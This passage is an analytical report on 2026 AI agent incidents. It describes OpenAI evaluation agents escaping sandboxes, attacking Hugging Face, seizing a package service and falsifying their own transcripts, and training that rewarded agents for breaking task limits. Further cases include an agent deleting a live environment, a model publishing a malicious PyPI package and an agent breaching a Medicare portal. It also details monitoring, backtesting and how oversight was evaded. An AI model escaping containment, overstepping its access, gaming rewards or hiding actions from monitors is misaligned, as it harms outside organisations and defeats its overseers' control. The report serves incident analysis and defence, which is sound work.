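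The share of attackers that ran on each model also doesn't show, by itself, which model was more likely to join the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model. But if 95% of the agents that OpenAI launched that week also ran on it, they were no more likely to join than agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model. The research model may well have been more dangerous, given how OpenAI trained it.

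### What a different scaffold and prompt changed

OpenAI ran a comparison that resembles a replay test. In it, replacing the plain research prompt with a production scaffold and system prompt could cut attacks on systems outside the task more than 100-fold.

This is the strongest experimental evidence about the incident, because OpenAI changed the conditions deliberately. It suggests that capability alone doesn't explain why the agents attacked other systems. With different instructions and surrounding software, a model of this kind mostly stays within its task.

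To separate the effects of the scaffold and the prompt, OpenAI would need to test two more versions, each with only one of the changes. Its report names ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and Codex's in another, so readers can't be sure what the production setup was.

OpenAI gives no counts for these experiments, and "could fall" may describe the best of several results. Suppose the model attacked outside systems in 100 of 200 runs with the plain prompt and in 1 of 200 with the production setup. That is a 100-fold fall, but one case in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.75%, which would make the fall only about 18-fold. An 18-fold fall would still be very useful, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents would have to plan for many more attacks than a 100-fold fall would imply.

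### What training had rewarded

The plain prompt doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. To find out, OpenAI searched the chain of thought, actions and outputs of millions of past runs, including runs from the training of the models involved. It found cases in which agents had broken out of the intended task and been rewarded for it.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It could only send inputs to the library and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, used this to access the library, and copied it. The copy matched perfectly, so the agent received a positive reward.

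Another agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make the post's "updated" time read exactly noon on a certain date. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time there. It was also rewarded. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so later agents became slightly more likely to look for an administrator account when they lacked a tool.

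OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began in legitimate training, where agents worked together through an official tool, and continued where there was no such tool.

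This explanation is plausible and fits the examples well, but the increase alone doesn't prove it, because other things change during training. A more capable model finds more ways out of a sandbox, and it may succeed at things it had attempted from the start. From May, agents in training could also come across the notes others had left in Artifactory. OpenAI had improved its searches with the incident in mind, which helps to find relevant examples but doesn't show how common they were in training runs that led to no incident.

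Two experiments could settle more of this. OpenAI could give the same tasks to versions of the model saved at different points in training, which would show whether the model had changed or only its tasks had. Better still, it could repeat part of the training without the rewards for probing and compare the two resulting models. The second experiment would be expensive, and both would require OpenAI to run models that it has good reason to keep restricted. Nobody outside the company has checked the training findings, because the question was out of scope for Wijk and colleagues.

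### Did the agents want solutions or the scorer?

The published accounts also disagree about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face:

| Account | Main motive | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stealing the test's solutions | What the agents did on its servers | It couldn't read the agents' reasoning |
| OpenAI | Finding or stealing solutions | Transcripts and a review of earlier training | It gives no count of the agents' motives |
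| Wijk and colleagues | Learning how the scorer worked | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | A model classified the motives, with little checking |

The best argument for the third account, which doesn't depend on the classifications, is that the agents already knew how to produce the flags by the time of the break-in, so stealing a list of them would have gained nothing. Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent suggested that the test computed its flags with a published formula and a default key. Another later extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched. The agents held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they needed to know how the scorer decided.

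A "solution" can also mean a working attack that uses the intended flaw, and an agent with a solvable task would have had reason to steal one. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents from the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting something connected with the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' runs, so at least 86 had both labels. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

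That split deserves little weight, because the two motives overlap.

A record of another agent's run could contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged one. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which fits either motive. The agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have differed from those that started the attack. The safest conclusion is that most agents wanted both solutions and information about the scorer, and that they continued after they had the flags because they were curious about the scorer.

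The difference affects what a company has to protect. If agents are looking for solutions, the company can keep those off any system the agents might reach. But if they are trying to learn how the scorer works, they may attack any organisation they identify as a possible source, even if it has no relevant information.

The transcript check that the agents feared didn't exist, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. If they had known this, most of them would probably have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. Their false belief is therefore a cause in the same sense as the suspect sentence in the refund prompt. But correcting it would have been a poor fix, because the agents would have cheated unnoticed and OpenAI would have recorded excellent scores.

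### Agent error or excess permissions?

A dispute over Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, concerned whether the agent or its user was to blame for a service interruption. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to a service run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended.

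Both explanations can be true. As in the refund example, the failure needed both causes. There would have been no interruption if Kiro had stopped to ask before deleting the environment, or if its permissions had been narrower.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool, or with an engineer working by hand. That is correct, but Kiro's judgement could still be at fault if Kiro is more likely to delete a live environment than an engineer with the same permissions and task. Amazon could test this by giving Kiro the original request 100 times in a realistic copy of the environment and counting the deletions. If Kiro deleted the environment in 40 of those runs and experienced engineers almost never did, its judgement would be a serious problem whatever permissions it had. Neither side has published a transcript or a test of this kind.

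Who has to act depends on which cause is accepted. If the cause was excess permissions, the team that granted them has to review its access rules, and other companies that use Kiro may assume the incident doesn't concern them. If the cause was the agent's error, Kiro's developers have to change the product and warn its customers. Amazon both runs AWS and sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in attributing the incident to excess permissions.

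A postmortem can avoid the argument by listing both causes and naming someone who can change each. At the shop, an engineer can replace the agent's password right away. The model's developer can address its tendency to remove obstacles, but won't know about the deleted table unless the shop reports it.

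## How does a diagnosis become a fix that lasts?

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the package service that its agents had taken over. Engineers also blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. On July 6, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, so the repair seemed to be working. But just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the service came back, an agent used it to open a public bug-tracking site. OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations only on July 7, so the agents taking them needed about a day at most to get past the repair.

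The engineers had closed the flaw they targeted. According to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, agents obtained new access tokens on July 9 but failed to turn them into administrator rights. The agents had reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. On July 13 they became administrators again through another flaw in how Artifactory processed packages for the Ruby programming language.

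### Closing routes and removing reasons

Suppose a package service has ten undiscovered flaws, and any agent that looks for a way out has a 1% chance of finding each one. If 1,000 agents are looking, closing nine flaws hardly helps, because the chance that at least one agent finds the last flaw is still over 99.99% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If only one agent is looking, the chance of an escape is about 10% even with all ten flaws open (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

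This calculation treats the agents as independent. In July they also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success was enough for hundreds of others.

A repair can therefore close a route or remove a condition that makes agents look for routes. The July repair only closed a route. The impossible tasks were still in the test, the agents still had very large budgets for working on them, and training had rewarded some of their predecessors for getting around obstacles. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls concentrating only on securing the test environment a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations are the same, will find whatever holes remain.

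She is right about the long run, but closing a route still prevents harm in the meantime. A company also can't remove every reason to look for flaws from a hacking test, since finding flaws is the task. But it can make sure that the permitted target has a flaw to find, and that an agent that can't find it has a way to stop.

### Ranking the corrections

The hierarchy of controls, a ranking long used in workplace safety, puts removing a danger above guarding against it, and guarding against it above telling people to be careful. The ranking below applies the same idea to agents, and fixes near the top depend on fewer things continuing to go right.

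| Correction | At the shop | What it depends on | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard | Agents work on a database with invented customers | Nobody brings the hazard back | A search of the agent's environment finds no live data, and finds none after later updates |
| 2. Limit permissions | The agent's account can't delete live tables | The database enforces its rules, and no stronger password is within reach | The database rejects the command from that account, and a search finds no other usable passwords |
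| 3. Isolate the agent | The sandbox has no connection to live systems | The barrier has no flaw that an agent can find | Capable agents try hard to get out and fail |
| 4. Monitor, with a duty to halt | A program watches for delete commands and stops the run | It recognises the danger, and someone or something acts in time | It catches incidents its designers hadn't seen, with few false alarms, and drills show how long a halt takes |
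| 5. Train the model | The developer trains it to ask before deleting | The lesson carries over to new situations | The failure rate falls in unfamiliar tasks and stays low after further training |
| 6. Instruct the model | A sentence in the prompt forbids deleting tables | The agent follows the sentence every time | Replays with and without the sentence differ clearly |

The ranking is by reliability, so the shop doesn't have to work in that order. It should add the sentence straight away, while somebody sets up the new account. OpenAI's comparison of prompts and scaffolds suggests that an instruction can have a large effect, but a company would be unwise to rely on an instruction alone.

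The first two corrections are the easiest to check. Evidence that isolation works goes out of date. If this year's agents spend a week attacking a sandbox and fail, the result is evidence only about this year's agents.

Training ranks fifth because it is so hard to verify, though it is the only correction in the table that could change what an agent tries to do when everything else fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on how training causes misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments (training tasks with their automatic scoring) that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave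 to the same degree.

This is good evidence that repairing faulty training tasks removes one reason agents look for routes. However, a language model simulated all the tool replies, so the agents never used a real system. It is also unclear how long improvements in behaviour last after training. In a separate study on using Claude to correct faults in a model's behaviour, Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks.

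### OpenAI's plan, cause by cause

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 lists its corrections under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Matching them to the causes makes it easier to see what each is for:

| What went wrong | Planned correction |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a package service that could reach it | Allow connections only to approved destinations, with separate controls on the sandbox and on the wider cluster; isolate, restrict or replace shared services |
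| Nobody was reading the transcripts | Monitor the chain of thought wherever a model has tools |
| Training had rewarded agents for getting around blocked tasks | Discourage unsafe behaviour with additional reward models; set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene in a training run |
| The on-call staff had no list of behaviours that required escalation | Define triggers by severity, including unauthorised coordination between runs |
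| It was unclear who should decide about stopping and restarting | Assign the right to pause, isolate, notify others and approve a restart |
| Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert | Pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The network controls are the strongest part of the plan because they rely on more than one barrier. OpenAI also intends to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. This matters because on July 19 agents created new public connections from inside OpenAI's cloud.

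The report's plan of action is weakest in how it handles faulty tasks. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the scale of training makes it hard to catch them all. Although OpenAI counts impossible tasks among the causes, the plan has no separate step for checking that a test's tasks can be solved. It relies on training agents to behave well when they are stuck. That training is worth doing because customers will also give agents impossible tasks, but in a company's own tests, checking that tasks are solvable would remove this cause directly.

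On July 19, the 30-minute rule would have required responders to pause the activity by 12:33, five hours before they began stopping the runs and more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule would also have mattered in June, when staff judged a true alert acceptable, because it allows work to continue only if an alert is proven false. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it would apply to a port sweep by supposedly isolated agents only if the list of triggers puts it in that category.

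Half an hour can also be too long. On July 11, agents extracted production credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 and posted them on their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do, so agents could keep acting for up to an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

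OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August 18, explains how the monitoring works. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. By the time of the post, OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it was holding back its largest planned training run. The extra computing and the delays give managers a reason to cut back on monitoring later, so a company should decide in advance who may reduce it and on what evidence.

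### Would the new monitoring have caught the break-in?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. It based this claim on backtesting, which means running the new system on old records. Backtesting is a sensible first check because a monitor that can't detect the incident it was built for is unlikely to detect others.

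The timing is plausible but imprecise. According to Business Today, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and over 30 hours before the breach. If the breach began at 04:38 on July 11, the alert would have come by about 22:38 on July 9. But agents first reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8, and an alert half an hour later would have come 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape, since its report describes another agent getting past the network controls on the night of July 9. If so, the result doesn't show whether the monitor would have reacted to the first escape.

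Either alert would have come in time for a pause late on July 9, which would have stopped the agents before they found the 14 Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on July 10. But a backtest covers only the software, not whether staff will act on an alert, and in June they let the run continue despite one. OpenAI's claim therefore depends at least as much on the new pause rule as on the new monitor, and only drills with real people can test the rule.

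The monitor also had an advantage on the July incident because its designers had studied that incident. They may have fitted it too closely to details such as messages in folder names, which the next incident may not share. The September escape was therefore a fairer test. Companies could create more such tests by exchanging records, then tuning a monitor on one company's incident and trying it on another's.

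Nor does a backtest on an incident measure false alarms. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents a day and has one real escape a month, which its monitor always catches:

| Rate of false alarms | False alarms a month | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 1,500 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 5,000 runs | 30 | About 3% |
| 1 in 50,000 runs | 3 | 25% |

All three monitors would pass the backtest. The first would send staff 50 false alarms a day. If a rule made them pause work whenever they were unsure, testing would halt or, more probably, staff would learn to dismiss alerts quickly. Something like this has happened at Anthropic. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

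A company can estimate the false alarm rate by running the monitor on a random sample of ordinary runs and having people check every alert. The sample has to be large, because even if 1,000 ordinary runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 15 false alarms a day for this company.

Anthropic reported a less favourable backtest in its later assessment of its own incidents. Its new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run would have missed the most serious case. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor judged that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic can now fix this weakness, for example by having a monitor judge the actions first, without seeing the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic's live monitors, which block an action before it runs, did catch the behaviour.

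### Turning an incident into a permanent test

When software engineers fix a bug, they usually write a regression test that recreates the conditions of the bug, and they rerun it after every later change to check that the bug hasn't returned. Agent incidents need the same kind of test, because a new model, prompt or scaffold can bring back a fault fixed months earlier.

The shop needs two tests for the deleted-table incident. One is an ordinary program that logs in with the agent's account and tries to delete an empty table created in the live system for this test. The database must reject every attempt, so a single successful deletion means the fix has failed.

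The other test checks the agent's behaviour. The shop restores a realistic copy of the system to its state at 13:58, just after the failed test, and lets the agent continue from there 200 times. Before the fix, the agent deleted the table in about 5% of such runs. Suppose the rate is now 1%. The shop can't require zero deletions, because an agent still at 1% would delete the table about twice in 200 runs. It could instead investigate whenever there are six or more deletions. An agent still at 1% would reach six less than 2% of the time, and if the rate had gone back to 5%, the test would miss it about 6% of the time.

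The shop should run both tests before each update goes live and give one engineer the authority to stop the update. Without that authority, a failed test is another warning that people can ignore.

Several companies have turned incidents into tests like these. An OpenAI model built for long tasks got around a restriction and opened a public request to change someone else's code on GitHub. Earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. According to Enterprise DNA, OpenAI paused the model and wrote new tests based on the failure before restoring access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task.

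Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose faulty setup puts the only solution outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the company's most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This is an improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the models' judgement in such a situation.

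The result is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might make the same claim there, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says this makes it cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

A behavioural test also becomes less reliable if developers train a model on it until it passes, because the model may learn to recognise that test and still fail a slightly different one. The shop can reduce this risk by changing the details, such as by having the agent encounter a locked file or a full disk, and by keeping some versions secret from whoever adjusts the prompt. Anthropic likewise kept one evaluation out of training when it measured whether its models still interpreted evidence in a biased way.

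### Looking back for earlier cases

Once investigators recognise a new kind of failure, they should search stored records for earlier cases, which is called a lookback review. The shop searched for similar commands and found one near miss.

Anthropic began a much larger one on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It picked out roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and had an AI agent search them. On July 30 it reported three incidents:

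- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of its exercise because their names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
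- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.

The earliest of these dated from April. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar points out that the case went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. That criticism seems fair. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records all along, but the company had automatically reviewed only a sample of most evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

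In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the agent's first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 180 days, that record would have been gone by August, so six months of retention can be too short for a lookback review.

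Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but a search that detected only half of all incidents would still do that about 6% of the time. Staff also knew about these cases when they designed the search. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have flagged a run in which an agent did damage entirely inside the company's network.

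### What changed at Anthropic

All four incidents happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, so no agent had to break out of anything to get online. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since revised that diagnosis. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever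 way allowed it to continue. Anthropic also says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The revision changes the fix. If an open connection had been the whole cause, closing it would have been enough. If the model also tends to explain away warnings, the same thing can happen wherever it has legitimate access to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported such a case in August. It had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a hacking test, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems.

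By August 31 Anthropic had made changes at most levels of the ranking. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until new measures were in place. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It built a classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, it modified the classifier so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some off until people could review them.

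Outside testers now have to meet several conditions:

- They check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet connection, unless the test needs one.
- They first let the model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet access.
- They confirm that each task has a solution in principle.
- They state which systems are in scope and watch the run as it happens.

The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording is a factual claim, and when it turned out to be false, Claude had a reason to think that anything it could reach must be part of a simulation. The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

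The solvability check is the most promising of these changes because it takes little effort and removes a reason for agents to look for workarounds. Giving every agent an approved way to report that it is stuck and end the task might be even better. The January case suggests why, though Anthropic has not yet studied it as closely as the others.

Some of this work had started much earlier. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after signs that it was learning to tailor its behavior to its scorer. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. These steps didn't prevent the problems in Mythos 5, which Anthropic later found to be the worst of its tested models at staying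 within bounds. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning and didn't find one. The trait has become less common in newer models, and the company suspects that better training environments are the reason.

### Did the fixes hold?

On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second such halt in three months, and that it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

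In September, as in July, an agent looked for a way around a limit and found one, though the route was new. The company responded much better this time. Monitors caught the model within minutes, and the company stopped related work as well as the run itself. In July, it had resumed testing two days after finding agents in control of a server.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns and used the time to attack its own defences. Its October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes new offline environments for training and evaluation, and a campaign in which the company's strongest models tried to break out. According to the statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across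 barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out harder routes, and the agents in July went to great effort. The best evidence that the repairs work would be a second campaign, run after the patches with newer agents and at least as much computing power, in which no agent gets out.

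One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so the software people were running stayed vulnerable for months afterwards. A team should therefore test the system in use before closing an incident, since a correction in the source code may not have reached that system.

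According to the same report, METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Lookback reviews uncovered other cases. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found and used developer keys for Department of Education data, but obtained only public information. In another, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents were supposed to visit these sites, so a sealed sandbox would not have been a usable fix. The cause resembles the one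 in AISI's test, where agents with legitimate access did more than anyone had asked.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) says that AISI has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs tests. AISI has resumed most of its work but calls this only the first phase.

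By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That number partly reflects a thorough search, but it also shows how much had gone unnoticed. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. The summer's other cases support her argument, because people found many of them only by searching old records, although the September alert counts against it because detection worked within minutes.

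A case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18 may have a new cause. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent whose context had been reset wrote but never ran scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour comes from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

If that suspicion is right, a correction for one fault helped produce another. The regression tests for prompt injection would not have revealed this, since the model may well have passed them. To check, OpenAI could reset the context of two versions of the model, one with the extra training and one without, and count how often each writes such scripts.

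## Who outside the company sees the records, and what must be reported?

Only OpenAI can run that comparison, because nobody else has both versions of the model. It also holds the transcripts and usually decides which outsiders may read them. The online shop would have the same power on a smaller scale. If its agent damaged a supplier's database, the supplier would know only what its own logs showed and what the shop chose to tell it.

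Victims need the records so they can limit the damage. If they don't know which credentials an agent took, they have to replace all their credentials. Other companies may be running the same faulty software, so they have good reason to want its name. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face's technical timeline didn't name the package service through which the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI identified it as Artifactory in a short update the next day.

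A company that investigates itself also has a stake in what it finds. A connection the company left open is cheaper to fix and less alarming to customers than a reckless model. Anthropic revised its own diagnosis from roughly the first of these to roughly the second, so self-investigation can work, but outsiders can't count on it.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed.

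OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing old runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

The portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody knew about the break-in for up to 54 of those days. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send the email, and the agency took five days to confirm the flaw and act. The Prime Minister's office was not told until September 19, so the government's reporting was slow too.

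The harm appears to have been small. An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. But OpenAI could not know in August whether anyone else had found the same flaw.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he said staff chose the inbox because they had treated the matter as a technical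 problem and looked for a technical contact.

Waiting for the full facts was a poor reason to delay this email, though it makes sense before publishing a postmortem. Services Australia needed to know that its server would run a stranger's instructions without a password. OpenAI could have told it that in one sentence in August and explained later why the agent had tried. Kwon said the company now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and that it had told the New South Wales government about a newer case within 48 hours.

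### Who should see what?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some records. Transcripts can contain personal details and passwords and create legal risk, so they are even harder to share than to keep. In October, for example, the Australian government was still considering whether the break-in was illegal. Until September 15, a public description of the Medicare flaw would have shown criminals how to get in. AI companies also treat their training details as trade secrets.

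Victims sometimes want secrecy as well. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

Most of these reasons apply far more to the public than to the victim. Services Australia ran the faulty server, so telling it about the flaw would not have helped an attacker. OpenAI could give it only the commands the agent had sent to that server. A regulator could read more under a duty of confidentiality, and the public could get a redacted account once the flaw was fixed. This approach works less well for legal exposure, because the victim is the party most likely to sue.

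### What the outside investigators were allowed to see

The fullest outside look at an agent incident so far is the METR and Redwood study of the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models for the analysis. They agreed on seven questions with the company on July 29. Three subjects that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations were out of scope:

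- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training

OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed.

The investigators' site visit was planned for two days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more during the visit. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

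On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After the second visit, the investigators warned that their transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them for a third visit, on August 15 and 16, and supplied the nearly complete set.

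The investigators did not learn until the last two days of the study that agents had successfully falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. This discovery changed the findings. If the study had ended on schedule, the public report would have treated those transcripts as accurate.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators could describe a redaction only in words that both sides accepted, but they state at the front of their report that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important without such a description. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and the company allowed 30 in the published one. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the model behind most of the attack, and those details bear directly on the cause. The investigators also could not run that model.

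The investigators still praised the arrangement and called it an excellent precedent. In a footnote, they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that needing a company's goodwill to get the next case can affect investigators' judgement.

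Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, one of the organisations that took part, complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the study covered only a small part of the incident, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He meant the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which fell outside the agreed dates. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, argued that outside inspectors get access to systems in the nuclear and aircraft industries, which also have secrets to protect. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in, supported publication, and would use the lessons to improve future investigations.

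Shlegeris has the stronger argument. OpenAI fixed the shortage of transcripts when the investigators asked, but more time would not have let them examine the transcripts from July 19, which could have shown whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it.

### Evaluators already in the building

Outside researchers could start investigating an incident much sooner if they already worked inside the company when it happened. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. On November 16, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

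OpenAI's terms give outside assessors less access than promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo's team may interview. It also reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article draws on the organisations' own announcements.

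Apollo's rules on publication are more encouraging. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know where the gaps are. However, these agreements cover assessments of models and safeguards, and don't give anyone the right to investigate future break-ins.

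### What the law requires

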